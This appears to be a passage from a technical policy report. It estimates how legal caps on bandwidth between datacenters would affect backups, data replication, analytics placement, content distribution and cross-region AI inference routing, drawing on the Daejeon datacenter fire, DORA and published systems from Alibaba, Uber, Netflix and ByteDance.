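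Copying the whole drive to another site would take 11 minutes under the loose cap, 19 hours under the middle cap and 79 days under the tight cap. Even under the tight cap, a copy started a few months before the fire would have finished in time.

Keeping that copy current would take up about 79% of the tight cap if 1% of the drive changed each day, as in the earlier example. The first full copy would then take between five months and a little over a year, because most of the bandwidth would go to changes. After that, the link could keep up. At this rate of change, the largest store that a link under the tight cap could protect is under a petabyte, even if the link carried nothing else.

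A ministry official told Asia Business Daily that the G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and that, unlike other systems, it had no backup. South Korea's state auditors later found that the datacenter had excluded it from backups because its contents were unstructured and large in volume, according to *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (김, 2026). The datacenter had excluded the fire service's big-data files for the same reason, and the fire destroyed those too.

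Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that the type of storage made an outside backup impossible. A technical limit seems unlikely, because reading 858 terabytes over 30 days takes about 330 megabytes per second, which a couple of ordinary hard disks can deliver when reading large files. Millions of small files would slow this down, but a big storage system has many disks. More likely, nobody had paid for a second system of the same size.

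The auditors found that 237 of the 709 systems at Daejeon kept their originals and backups in the same computer room. Only 54 had a disaster recovery system, and the datacenter used just seven of those in the recovery. *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, which relied on an early count of 647 systems, lists 28 with standby servers that could take over at once and 19 with a second copy of the data but no servers ready to run it. None of the 96 systems that the fire destroyed had standby servers.

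Daejeon is therefore poor evidence of what a link cap would do, though it shows that data can lack an off-site copy even when bandwidth is available. An estimate would be too high if it counted every missing backup as an effect of the cap, because some organizations would have no backup anyway. But officials who skip a backup because the data is large and the storage slow would probably skip more if the link were slow too.

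The government's response will also add to the traffic between sites. It plans disaster recovery systems for 97 major systems by 2028 and expects to close the Daejeon center in 2030 (한, 2026, *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*). The new goal for the most important systems is recovery within one hour (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). One hour is enough to move 45 terabytes at the middle cap and 450 gigabytes at the tight cap. At the tight cap, the government would therefore need standby servers beside an up-to-date copy of the data for all but the smallest of these systems.

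### Legal duties to keep distant backups

The law requires some organizations to have backups. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, trading venues and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must have a backup policy that says which data it copies and how often, depending on how critical the data is. It must also set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, and the time objectives must hold in extreme scenarios. Central securities depositories, which keep the official records of who owns shares and bonds, must also have a second processing site far enough away that the same event would not affect both.

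A 2024 EU regulation that implements the NIS2 cybersecurity directive also requires cloud providers and datacenter operators to store backups far enough from the main site to escape a disaster there.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 disrupted financial firms in lower Manhattan, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued joint guidance in 2003. They asked organizations that clear and settle trades in critical markets to aim to recover within two hours, and the largest firms in those markets to aim for four. They also advised placing backup sites far enough away to avoid the same risks as the primary site, but chose not to set a minimum distance. Regulation SCI, a binding SEC rule from 2014, requires stock exchanges and clearing agencies to maintain geographically diverse backups designed to resume trading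 by the next business day and restore critical systems within two hours.

None of these rules sets a minimum link speed, so a cap would put a firm in breach only if the firm could no longer meet its objectives with the bandwidth it had left.

The loose cap should cause few problems. It allows 9 petabytes to be moved in two hours, compared with 90 terabytes under the middle cap and 0.9 terabytes under the tight cap. A clearing house that must resume within two hours normally has a standby site with current data, so it would not need to move its whole store during the recovery. However, it must send changes to that site promptly on ordinary days. A firm whose critical records change by one terabyte a day needs an average of 93 Mbps to do this, or about 9% of the tight cap. Such a firm could probably comply with any of the three caps if it had its own link and its peak traffic was not many times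 the average.

Most firms that rent cloud servers share inter-site links with other customers, and ten firms of that size would nearly fill the tight cap. A provider could put regulated customers first, as Meta does with its higher classes of traffic, but everyone else's backups would then fall behind even faster. Providers don't currently have to reserve bandwidth this way. Under DORA, a bank stays responsible for compliance when it hires a cloud provider, so it would be in breach even though the provider controlled the link and the cap caused the shortage.

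DORA lets firms set their own recovery point objectives, so a bank could accept a longer one for its email archive, which it could send by truck, and keep the strict one for its payment records. It could not send payment records by truck, because a bank that loses a day of completed transfers no longer knows how much money its customers have. A drafter who chose the tight cap would need to resolve this conflict in the law, either by reserving part of each link for regulated backups or by telling financial supervisors which recovery objectives to relax.

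## Data replication and storage tiering

Operators replicate data for reasons besides backup, keeping copies at more than one site and updating them as the data changes. They replicate databases so that users on several continents can work with the same records, and they copy large datasets to sites with processors available to analyze them. Storage tiering moves data between fast, expensive storage and slow, cheap storage depending on how often it is used, which adds traffic between sites when the cheap storage is somewhere else. Operators can avoid or postpone much of this traffic.

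### Synchronous and asynchronous copying

In synchronous copying, a storage system confirms a write only after the distant site has stored it too. If a bank copies its accounts this way, every transfer it has confirmed exists in two places. In asynchronous copying, the system confirms the write immediately and sends the copy later, so a disaster can destroy confirmed writes that have not yet been copied.

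Distance limits synchronous copying. A signal in fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip takes half a millisecond between sites 50 km apart and 60 milliseconds between sites 6,000 km apart, roughly the width of the Atlantic. If each change to an account has to wait for the previous one to be copied, the account can change 2,000 times a second over the short distance and about 17 times a second over the long one. More bandwidth would not raise these rates. An asynchronous system doesn't wait for the remote copy, so it is limited by bandwidth and hardly affected by distance.

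Large cloud storage services combine synchronous and asynchronous replication. According to Google Cloud's *Data availability and durability*, Google confirms a write once the data is in at least two availability zones of one region. If the customer has paid for storage in two regions, Google then copies the data to the second one asynchronously. Microsoft makes three copies synchronously in the first region and three more asynchronously in the second.

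If the cap is too low, asynchronous copies fall behind, and users notice nothing until a disaster. Synchronous writes queue for the link, which slows the application. This matters most inside a region, if its zones are at separate sites and the cap applies between them. Three zones have six connections, counting each direction separately. If every new byte has to cross one of them, the region could accept uploads at no more than 6 Gbps under the tight cap. That is 750 megabytes per second, which a few hard disks can write. The middle cap would allow 600 Gbps, or about 6.5 petabytes a day.

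### Databases spread over several regions

A database that must give the same answer everywhere commonly keeps three or five copies in different regions and confirms a write once a majority have stored it. Other databases have one main copy and update the rest asynchronously. Azure SQL Database allowed up to four such secondary copies in 2017, according to *DCCast* (Noormohammadpour, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2017).

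Databases need little bandwidth for their size because they send only the records that change. A busy database making 10,000 writes a second, at 2 kilobytes each, would send 160 Mbps to each copy, which is 16% of the tight cap. A company with its own link could therefore run a database this busy across regions under any of the three caps. A cloud provider could not do the same for its customers at the tight cap, because six such databases would nearly fill the link. The middle cap has room for about 600.

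Creating a new copy takes more bandwidth than keeping an existing one up to date. Copying a 50-terabyte database to a new region takes about an hour at the middle cap and nearly five days at the tight one, and changes made during the transfer then have to be sent too.

### Copying within a promised time

Object storage holds files of any kind, such as photos, logs and backups. The three largest cloud providers all state how quickly they copy these files to a second region.

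| Service | Stated time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google, default | 99.9% of new files within 1 hour, all within 12 hours | Design targets |
| Google, turbo replication | All new files within 15 minutes | Only between two regions sold as a pair |
| AWS, Replication Time Control | 99.9% of files within 15 minutes | Guarantee lapses above a default quota of 1 Gbps |
| Azure, geo priority replication | Second region at most 15 minutes behind for 99% of the month | Guarantee lapses while an account exceeds 1 Gbps |
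| Azure, standard | Usually less than 15 minutes behind | No guarantee |

The AWS terms come from AWS's *Meeting compliance requirements with S3 Replication Time Control*, and the terms for Azure's paid service from Microsoft's *Azure Storage Geo Priority Replication*.

The 1 Gbps threshold at AWS and Microsoft happens to equal the tight cap. One customer using the full 1 Gbps would fill a link under that cap, while it would take 100 such customers to fill one under the middle cap and 10,000 under the loose cap. Two regions with three sites each have nine pairs of sites between them, so even if the provider could spread the load evenly, the tight cap would allow only 9 Gbps in each direction, which is very little for two large regions.

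Most customers usually stay far below their quota, but they often upload in bursts. In 15 minutes, a link can carry 1.1 petabytes at the loose cap, 11 terabytes at the middle cap and 113 gigabytes at the tight cap. Google's turbo promise covers files of any size. Even with the link to itself, a 5-terabyte file would take 11 hours at the tight cap, which is far too long for the turbo promise and barely within the default one.

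How a provider measures its replication target affects how it could ration a scarce link. AWS counts files, so it could send small files first and still meet its target if fewer than 0.1% of files were late, even if those files held most of the data. Microsoft measures how far behind the whole account is, so one large late file would count against it.

The penalties for missing these promises are small. Under AWS's *Amazon S3 Replication Time Control Feature Service Level Agreement* (2022), a customer gets back 10% of the charges for the service if slightly too few files arrive on time, and 100% of the charges if fewer than 95% of files do. The agreement excludes delays caused by factors outside AWS's reasonable control, and AWS could argue that a legal cap is such a factor. If that argument succeeded, customers would bear the whole loss.

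### Bringing jobs and data together

Companies that analyze large amounts of data often have idle processors in one datacenter and the data in another. They can copy the data to the processors, run the job where the data is, or leave the data in place and read it across the link between the datacenters. Reading across the link wastes the most bandwidth if several jobs read the same data.

*Yugong* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) describes how Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud provider, dealt with heavy traffic between its datacenters. Its analytics platform ran seven million jobs a day, and they read 26% of their data, or hundreds of petabytes a day, from another datacenter. The links between datacenters had become a bottleneck and a large part of the platform's operating cost.

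Yugong, the system Alibaba built in response, reduces the traffic in three ways. It moves groups of related tables and jobs into the same datacenter. It copies a day's portion of a table to another datacenter if jobs there will read more data from it, in total, than the portion contains. The data then crosses the link once, and later reads are local. Most of the jobs repeat every day, so the system can plan ahead. Finally, it sends some jobs to the datacenter that has their data and returns only the results, which are usually much smaller than the input.

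On a typical day, Yugong cut traffic between seven datacenters by 76%. The reduction ranged from 14% at one datacenter to 88% at the one that had been receiving the most traffic.

Alibaba doesn't publish the exact volume. If we assume a round total of 200 petabytes a day, traffic between each pair of datacenters averaged about 440 Gbps in each direction before Yugong and 106 Gbps after it, which is close to the middle cap. But the traffic was very uneven. One datacenter received about half of it or more, and even after an 88% cut, each of its incoming links would carry roughly 170 to 310 Gbps.

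Uber has since found further savings. Park, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai*, studied Uber's 300 petabytes of analytics data as the company moved part of it from its own datacenters to a public cloud. Without planning, the split would send more than 1.5 Tbps between the two and cost $1.2 million a week in transfer fees. Yugong keeps data together by owner, but at Uber only 10% of reads were of data with the same owner as the job. Moirai instead goes by which jobs use which tables. It first copies the few tables that many jobs need. Copying about 0.2% of the data removed 59% of the links between jobs and data. In a replay of four months of Uber's records, Moirai cost 97% less than Yugong.

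That saving is in money and includes storage and a dedicated line, so it does not convert directly into bandwidth. Uber's traffic would need to fall by 93% to fit under the middle cap, and the result suggests that this is achievable. The amount Uber actually copies may already be close to that cap. Briefly's *Hybrid Cloud Data at Uber* reports more than a petabyte a day, which would average at least 93 Gbps if it all went between one pair of sites. Mitchell's *Uber uses Google Cloud to prioritise critical traffic* (2026) reports that Uber has also begun to sort the traffic on some of its links to Google Cloud, so that applications customers are using take priority over data transfers.

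These savings can make jobs slower. Zhang, Kashaf and colleagues (2024) explain in *ResLake* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, often has more bandwidth between its datacenters than it needs, so its scheduler tries to finish jobs sooner rather than minimize traffic. Nearly half of the jobs read data from another datacenter. The scheduler shortened the average job by 20%, and a cap would probably reverse some of that gain.

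ByteDance would have a lot of traffic left to cut, since 1% of its tables cause more than 90% of the traffic between its datacenters. At Alibaba, 0.57% of tables caused 80% of it. But a company that already copies its most popular tables can't save the same bandwidth again. Yugong's 76% is therefore a reasonable guide for an operator that has never tried to reduce this traffic, but too optimistic for one like Alibaba.

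### Sending one copy onward

Better placement doesn't help with data that every site needs, such as a search index. An operator can still save bandwidth by sending one copy to a distant continent and making the other copies from that one, as Google does. Noormohammadpour and colleagues simulated a related method on a map of Google's network with 12 sites and 19 links. Their system sends one stream of data, and switches along the way duplicate it wherever the routes divide. With two to six destinations, it used 20 to 50% less bandwidth than sending separate copies.

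Cloud customers can do something similar to reduce transfer fees. *Cloudcast* (Wooders, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which copying a terabyte from Google's cloud directly to six AWS regions costs $720, while sending it to one inexpensive AWS region and copying it onward from there costs $240. Compared with AWS's own service for copying to several regions, the Cloudcast system was up to 61.5% cheaper and 2.3 times as fast.

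If the law counts traffic on each fiber, forwarding one copy from site to site saves as much as the simulation suggests. If it counts data by where it starts and ends, six direct copies use the allowances of six different pairs of sites, and forwarding helps only when some of those pairs are busier than others.

Cloudcast also splits a file into pieces and sends them by different routes at the same time, so operators already have software that could get around a cap on each pair of sites.

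### Moving old data to cheaper sites

People look at most files soon after uploading them and rarely afterwards. Facebook's *f4*, a presentation on the company's storage system for older photos and videos, reports that requests for a file fall about a hundredfold in 60 days. An operator can therefore move old files to slower disks, and possibly to a site where land and power are cheap. According to Nawrot and Morton, the exact location of such cold data matters little to Google.

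An operator can wait until traffic is low to send old data to a distant site, but the average transfer rate still has to stay under the cap. If a site takes in 100 terabytes of photos and video a day and its storage is full, it has to move out about the same amount, which requires an average of 9.3 Gbps. The middle cap leaves plenty of room for this. Under the tight cap, the operator could send out only a tenth of its old data and would have to keep the rest. It could still move those files to cheaper disks in the same building, which would preserve most of the savings from tiering but not those from using the distant site.

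Recalling data is more urgent, because somebody is usually waiting for it. If a broadcaster wants 200 terabytes of old footage back, the transfer takes, at best, under three minutes at the loose cap, about four and a half hours at the middle cap and 18 days at the tight cap. *Reexamining Paradigms of End-to-End Data Movement* (2025) finds that storage, host computers, software and security measures often keep real transfers below the speed of the link. The three-minute figure is especially unlikely, since few archives can read 200 terabytes that quickly. At the tight cap, the link would almost certainly be the slowest part of the transfer.

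An operator can avoid some recalls by processing the data at the archive. The broadcaster could search the footage there and bring back only the scenes it wants. This requires processors at a site that the operator chose for cheap storage.

### Coded fragments in place of full copies

Erasure coding can protect data as well as full copies do, with less redundancy and therefore less disk space, as Cook, Primmer and de Kwant explain in *Comparing cost and performance of replication and erasure coding* (2013). The system divides the data into blocks and calculates extra blocks, called parity, which it can use to recover lost blocks.

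Facebook's f4 storage system used one code to protect data within a datacenter and another to protect against the loss of a whole datacenter. According to *f4* (2014), a summary of the system's design, the first code added four parity blocks to every ten blocks of data. Any ten of the 14 are enough to recover the data, and the scheme takes up 1.4 bytes of disk for each byte stored. For the second code, f4 paired each block with a different block at a second site and stored the exclusive or (XOR) of the two at a third. The XOR records where the two blocks differ, bit by bit, so the system can use it and either block to calculate the other. This means storing three blocks for every two protected, which brings the total to 2.1 bytes. Keeping a second coded copy at another site would have taken 2.8 bytes, and Facebook's previous system needed 3.6.

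*Giza*, by Chen, Mu and colleagues, describes a storage system that Microsoft researchers designed to spread erasure-coded data even more widely, across datacenters around the world. It needs only one round trip between sites as long as nobody else is changing the same file. Uluyol, Huang and colleagues (2020) recommend similar coding for web services that need consistent data in several regions. They found that it brought cost and delay close to the theoretical optimum.

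Public cloud services at least sometimes store full copies of data in different regions, as Microsoft's standard geo-redundant storage does. Google uses erasure coding to spread data over many devices, but doesn't document whether the fragments of one file span regions. ByteDance has an erasure-coded store for seldom-read files. Large operators don't disclose how much data they keep as fragments spread across sites, and only that data would be subject to the problem described next.

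Coding saves disks but uses more bandwidth during repairs. f4 limits the traffic between sites by repairing a broken disk with blocks from the same building. Suppose an operator with 10,000 disks of 24 terabytes at a site relied on the XOR blocks alone, without local parity. If 1.5% of the disks failed each year, one would fail every 2.4 days. Rebuilding it would require another site to send 24 terabytes, which would take 2.2 days at the tight cap if all of it crossed one link. Routine repairs would then take up about 90% of that link's capacity, so the operator would have to add local parity under the tight cap.

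### The storage a cap would add

Even with local parity, losing a whole site requires a large transfer. Suppose a provider keeps 100 petabytes of old photos at three sites in f4's layout, using 210 petabytes of disk, and a fire destroys one site. Not counting local parity, each site held about 33 petabytes of photos and 17 petabytes of XOR blocks.

The two surviving sites can calculate the missing photos by exchanging blocks. If each rebuilds half of them, each needs 16.7 petabytes from the other. The provider also wants to fill a replacement site with the 50 petabytes that burned, so that the photos can survive another disaster. The surviving sites can split this work too, each receiving 25 petabytes from the other and sending 25 petabytes of rebuilt blocks to the new site.

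| | Loose cap | Middle cap | Tight cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding all missing photos | 3.7 hours | 15 days | 4.2 years |
| Filling the replacement site | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 6.3 years |

Fifteen days may be acceptable for old photos, because the provider can rebuild individual photos on request. It would not be acceptable for data that customers need to read in bulk. At the tight cap, neither task would finish in a useful time. The provider could then store more full copies instead of relying on fragments.

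| Layout | Disk per byte stored | Disk for 100 petabytes | Added disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments at three sites | 2.1 bytes | 210 petabytes | None |
| Two full copies, spread over three sites | 2.8 bytes | 280 petabytes | 70 petabytes (33%) |
| Fragments at three sites and a full copy at a fourth | 3.5 bytes | 350 petabytes | 140 petabytes (67%) |

With two full copies, every photo stays readable after the fire, and the provider needs a third more disk space. But a second disaster could still destroy data while the provider replaces the lost copies, which would take 31 days at the middle cap. Replacement takes longer than with fragments because each site holds more data. To guard against a second disaster, the provider could keep the fragments and add a full copy at a fourth site. Any two of the four sites could then burn down without losing data. The full copy would add 140 petabytes,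 enough to fill about 5,800 disks of 24 terabytes.

The provider would also have to get the full copy to the fourth site. If each of the original sites sent its own third of the photos, the transfer would take about seven hours at the loose cap, 31 days at the middle cap and eight and a half years at the tight cap. A provider that expected a tight cap would have to make the copy before the cap took effect, or send it by truck.

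### Where each use degrades and stops

The loose cap would do little harm to any of these uses. In the table, a use counts as degraded if operators have to accept noticeable delays or buy extra equipment. It counts as stopped if a large provider's link can carry only a small part of the traffic, even if a single company with its own link could continue.

| Use | Degrades at | Stops at | Main reason |
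|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous copying between sites in one region | Middle, in the largest regions | Tight | Uploads wait for the link |
| Databases spread over regions | Tight, for a company with its own link | Tight, for a provider's shared links | Six busy databases nearly fill the tight cap |
| Copying files within 15 minutes | Middle, during bursts | Tight | One customer can fill the tight cap |
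| Copying analytics data | Middle, even with good placement | Tight | Popular datacenters receive hundreds of Gbps |
| Moving old data to a distant site | Middle, above about a petabyte a day | Tight | Old data leaves as fast as new data arrives |
| Recalling old data | Middle | Tight, beyond a few terabytes | Someone is waiting for the whole transfer |
| Rebuilding fragments after losing a site | Middle | Tight | The survivors have to exchange petabytes |

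## Content distribution

When a million people watch the same video, the company behind it usually sends one copy from its datacenter to each of many edge sites, which are small facilities that store popular content and serve it to nearby users. Web images, software updates and game files reach people the same way. The datacenter that holds the original is called the origin, and only the traffic between the origin and the edge sites could fall under a link cap. Some kinds of content need far more of this traffic than others, and a law could restrict almost none of it or all of it.

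### What an edge site needs from the origin

The hit rate is the share of requests that an edge site can answer from its own copies. In the example that Google Cloud's *Cloud CDN overview* gives, a site with a hit rate of 60% has to fetch the other 40% from the origin. Measured in data:

traffic from the origin = user demand × (1 − hit rate)

Google places caches inside internet providers' networks, mainly for YouTube. According to Google's *Introduction to GGC*, these caches typically serve 70 to 90% of cacheable traffic. A cache that sends users 100 Gbps therefore needs 10 to 30 Gbps from elsewhere.

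Dividing the cap by the share of misses, then by the bit rate per stream, gives the largest audience one capped link can support. Arelion's *A connectivity milestone* equates 200 Tbps with 40 million high-definition streams, or 5 Mbps each. With 5 Mbps streams and an 80% hit rate, a link supports about 1,000 viewers at the tight cap, 100,000 at the middle cap and 10 million at the loose cap.

A larger audience could still watch videos already in the cache, which the cap doesn't affect. For example, an edge site with 200,000 viewers would need 1 Tbps in total, including 200 Gbps from the origin. The middle cap would block half of that 200 Gbps, or 10% of all viewing. The tight cap would block nearly all of it, or about 20%. The blocked videos would be unpopular ones, at least at first. New videos arrive over the same link, so the cache's hit rate would fall unless the operator sent the popular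 ones first.

A cap would restrict new edge sites more than established ones. Google doesn't load its caches in advance, so a new cache initially needs as much incoming traffic as its users demand. Under the tight cap, it could serve only 200 viewers at first.

A cache miss doesn't always reach the origin. Google's caches can fetch a video from one another as well as from its main datacenters. For this reason Fastly, which runs edge sites for other companies, distinguishes the hit rate at the edge from the global hit rate, the share of traffic that stays off the origin. Google's 70 to 90% is an edge rate, so the examples above probably overstate how much traffic crosses the links from its datacenters.

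### Filling edge sites at quiet hours

Netflix can plan further ahead than YouTube because it chooses its own catalog. It puts servers in internet providers' networks and loads them with the titles it expects people to watch. Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix's Masterclass* reports that there are more than 18,000 of these servers.

Netflix tells internet providers to expect the updates in a 12-hour window, normally from 2 a.m. to 2 p.m. local time, when viewing is low. Its larger model, the storage appliance, downloads at up to 1.2 Gbps, or 6.5 terabytes per window. The smaller one, the global appliance, downloads at up to 0.4 Gbps, or 2.1 terabytes per window. Netflix's *Open Connect Appliances* puts their delivery speeds at about 200 and 80 Gbps, so both can send data more than 160 times as fast as they download it.

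Even the tight cap would do little harm to content distribution. A storage appliance with its own link would need 14.4 hours to receive its 6.5 terabytes, slightly longer than the window. Ten appliances at one site would need six days if they all fetched different files from the same origin. But neighboring servers copy files from each other, and servers at different sites can too, which takes much of this load off the origin.

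Game releases also benefit from edge sites. Akamai, which delivers content for other companies, has servers in 4,400 locations. Its traffic peaked at 200 Tbps in March 2021. Converge Digest's *Akamai hits peak traffic load of 200 Tbps* (2021) lists large game downloads, a sporting event and software updates among the causes.

Suppose a million people download a new 100-gigabyte game. They receive 100 petabytes in total, but sending one copy to each of 4,400 locations takes only 440 terabytes, or 0.44% of that. If the cap applies separately to the origin's link with each location, every copy arrives within 13 minutes under the tight cap and within 8 seconds under the middle cap.

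If the law instead capped the total traffic leaving the origin at 1 Gbps, sending the 440 terabytes would take 41 days. The publisher could avoid most of that delay by sending out a few copies and having the edge sites pass them on.

### Live video

Operators can't send live video the night before, but they can still limit the traffic from the origin, and for a big event the reduction is very large.

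Liu, Lynch and Newton, in *Netflix Live Origin*, describe how Netflix does this. Each broadcast exists in many versions, with different picture qualities, languages and advertisements. At each of the main edge sites, only designated servers may fetch a given version from the origin. The traffic therefore depends mostly on the number of versions and sites, and hardly at all on the number of viewers. Netflix reached 65 million simultaneous streams during a boxing match in 2024. At 5 Mbps each, that would be 325 Tbps. The engineers' rough estimate of the worst case at the origin was on the order of 100 Gbps, about 0.03% as much. (They estimated it when designing the system, so it is not a measurement from the fight.)

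Even if all 100 Gbps went over one link, it would just fit under the middle cap, and Netflix spreads it over several sites. The load should be much smaller in normal operation. If an event has 100 versions averaging 5 Mbps, each main edge site needs 500 Mbps. That is half of the tight cap, so one event would fit but three at once would not. Netflix can already ration a shortage by serving people watching live before people who have rewound.

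Platforms where anyone can broadcast need much more traffic from the origin for each viewer. *Medley* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) reports that ByteDance's internal live traffic, from its datacenters to its edge clusters, was once 42% as large as its traffic to viewers. A broadcast with about 130 viewers went to 52 edge clusters, nearly half of which served fewer than two people. ByteDance cut this ratio of internal to viewer traffic to 24% by steering viewers of the same broadcast to the same clusters. It has since begun to split broadcasts into parts and deliver each part from a different cluster, which cut internal bandwidth costs by a further 77% where it was used.

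Streams with few viewers use bandwidth least efficiently. *HCDN* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that streams with fewer than ten viewers used 1.7 bytes of internal traffic for every byte delivered, compared with less than 0.26 for streams with at least 100. More than 80% of ByteDance's streams had fewer than 100 viewers. If a cap forced the company to drop some streams, dropping the smallest would save the most bandwidth per viewer lost.

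The median ByteDance edge cluster has 1.9 Gbps of bandwidth. If it takes in 24% of that, or about 0.45 Gbps, it fits under the tight cap. The links out of the datacenters are more of a problem, because each one feeds many clusters. If a broadcast takes 2 Mbps, a link could carry 500 different broadcasts at the tight cap, 50,000 at the middle cap and 5 million at the loose cap. ByteDance serves millions of streams, though no single link has to carry them all.

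### Pages and uploads that no cache can hold

Edge sites can't store a page that a datacenter makes for one person. Google separates the traffic through its caches into high-volume traffic, mostly YouTube video, and low-volume traffic for sites such as its search engine and Gmail. The caches hold none of the data needed to answer low-volume requests. According to Google's *Our Edge Network is how we connect with ISPs to get traffic*, the edge passes such a request to the nearest datacenter, which generates the response.

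These pages are small. If a million people each open one page a minute and each page needs 100 kilobytes of fresh data, the datacenter has to send about 13 Gbps. The middle cap easily allows that. The tight cap is about 13 times too low, so even giving pages priority over all other traffic would not be enough.

Caching doesn't reduce upload traffic either, because each photo or document is new. Uploads already strain some connections. Google told network operators in a talk that sudden spikes in traffic for its Drive and storage services often congest shared ports at internet exchanges, where networks swap traffic, and that cloud customers lose data packets as a result. At 100 terabytes a day, the volume in the earlier example of moving old files, uploads would average 9.3 Gbps, about nine times the tight cap.

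### Which links the law covers

The cap could apply only to traffic between large datacenters. Edge sites could still fetch content from any datacenter at full speed, and users could still upload to any of them. The companies' backbones for user traffic, which Google and Meta already keep separate from their internal backbones, would mostly fall outside the cap.

Such a datacenter-only cap would still slow the copying of new videos between datacenters. At the tight level, a company that couldn't copy 9.3 Gbps of uploads could leave each video where it arrived and let distant edge sites fetch it from there. Viewers might wait slightly longer for an unpopular video to start. The cap could disrupt live events more. *Intelligent Live Origin and Resilient Streaming* (Liu, Ummadisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes storage that copies live video among four cloud regions, so that a broadcast survives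 the failure of one. Netflix designed it to copy hundreds of megabytes, presumably per second, which would be somewhere between 1 and 8 Gbps. The tight cap might force Netflix to use fewer regions, which the design allows.

A training run might send its updates between datacenters through an edge site. To limit this, a drafter could instead cap every link leaving a site with accelerators, including links to edge sites and internet providers. This all-links cap would cover the cloud regions where companies host their websites, if the datacenters there contain accelerators.

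The table compares the two versions, assuming that each kind of traffic has its own link. The audiences and file sizes are the invented but plausible ones from the examples above.

| Traffic | Datacenter-only cap, any level | All-links cap, loose | All-links cap, middle | All-links cap, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video for 200,000 viewers | Almost no loss | No loss | 10% of viewing lost | 20% of viewing lost |
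| Nightly update of one Netflix storage appliance | No loss | No loss | No loss | Takes 14.4 hours instead of 12 |
| A 100-gigabyte game, to each edge site | No loss | Takes under a second | Takes 8 seconds | Takes 13 minutes |
| A large live event in 100 versions | Fewer backup regions at the tight level | No loss | No loss | Fits, but three events do not |
| Live broadcasts by users | Almost no loss | 5 million at once | 50,000 at once | 500 at once |
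| Personalized pages for a million people | Almost no loss | No loss | No loss | More than 90% lost |
| Uploads of 100 terabytes a day | Slower copying at the tight level | No loss | No loss | About 89% lost |

Operators could reduce the losses at the middle level. An edge site that fetched videos from two datacenters would have two allowances, enough to make up the whole 10%. Or the operator could halve the data rate for the 40,000 people watching videos that are not in the cache, with some loss of picture quality. Neither would work at the tight level, where the same edge site would need 200 datacenters or video at 25 kilobits per second.

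The two versions of the cap therefore differ most at the tight level. Under an all-links cap at 1 Gbps, people could still watch last month's popular films but mostly couldn't open their email. A datacenter-only cap at the same rate would hardly affect either, except through its effects on the databases behind the email service.

### Accelerators at edge sites

The choice between the two versions will matter less if edge sites count as AI datacenters. For example, a rule for links with accelerators at both ends would not cover an ordinary cache, but it would once the operator installs accelerators at the same site.

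Operators are already installing GPUs across their content distribution networks, mostly to answer AI queries close to users. Cloudflare's *Build, monitor, and secure AI applications* listed 210 cities with GPUs in the second quarter of 2025. By 2026 Cloudflare had GPUs in more than 220 of its roughly 335 cities. Akamai's *AKAM Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) describes a rollout of thousands of Nvidia GPUs across its network.

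Separating the caches from the AI chips would be awkward for a company like Cloudflare, because every server in its network runs customers' programs and security services as well as storing content (Cloudflare, *500 Tbps of capacity*, 2026). If the law counted whole sites, the company would have to move its GPUs to other buildings or accept the cap on its web traffic in the cities where it keeps them. The cap would also apply between edge sites that both had GPUs, which would slow the copying between neighboring sites that now keeps traffic off the origin.

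If the cap applied only to sites above a minimum amount of computing power, such as the 16-H100 threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, most of these sites would be exempt for now. If Akamai's rollout came to 5,000 GPUs spread evenly over 4,400 locations, each location would have about one. But operators will probably install the most accelerators in the cities with the most users, so the first edge sites to cross the threshold would tend to be those that need the most video from the origin.

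## Moving AI inference between regions

Operators install accelerators in many places partly so that a user's request can go wherever one is free. Cloud providers now sell this routing as a standard feature of their AI services. It lets them send work to another site when the first one fails or is full (failover), and it keeps expensive chips busy while nearby users are asleep. A bandwidth cap would affect transfers between sites very unevenly. A short question takes up a few kilobytes, but the intermediate data a model calculates from it can take up hundreds of megabytes, and the model itself several terabytes.

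### Routing services on sale today

Amazon Bedrock lets AWS customers use AI models from Anthropic and other developers. A customer can send a request to one region and let AWS choose another region to answer it. At first AWS chose only among regions in the same geography, such as the US, the EU or Asia-Pacific. It then added an option that uses regions worldwide (*Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025). The global option costs about 10% less than the single-geography option. With either option, the request stays on AWS's own network, so it would use the links that a cap covers.

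The possible destinations depend on where the request starts. In an example from AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, a request from Ohio can go to Ohio, northern Virginia or Oregon, while one from Oregon can go only to Oregon or northern Virginia. AWS never changes the destinations in a geographic list, which suits customers whose data must stay in certain countries. The global list grows as AWS adds regions.

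Microsoft and Google offer much the same choice. Microsoft's *deployment types* lists a global option, a "data zone" option that stays within the US or the EU, and a single-region option. The global option gets new models first and starts with the highest usage limits. Microsoft also sells batch processing at half price to customers who can wait about 24 hours. Directions on Microsoft (2024) reported that in late 2024 the data zone option cost 10% more than the global one, and reserved capacity in a single region cost twice as much per hour as reserved global capacity.

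Google's global endpoint is a single address that takes requests from anywhere and sends each one to a region with free capacity. Google Cloud's *About accessing the Vertex AI API* recommends this endpoint to customers who repeatedly reach one region's limits.

Global routing doesn't always protect a customer from a disaster. Microsoft warns that an interruption in a customer's primary region affects all traffic that first arrives there, even under the global option. Accelerators elsewhere may be working, but requests can't reach them through the failed region, so the customer needs a second deployment and a way to switch to it.

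Some users can reach certain models only by sending requests to another region. *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, was available in only three AWS regions, while the smaller Claude Haiku was available in many more.

### When a distant region answers sooner

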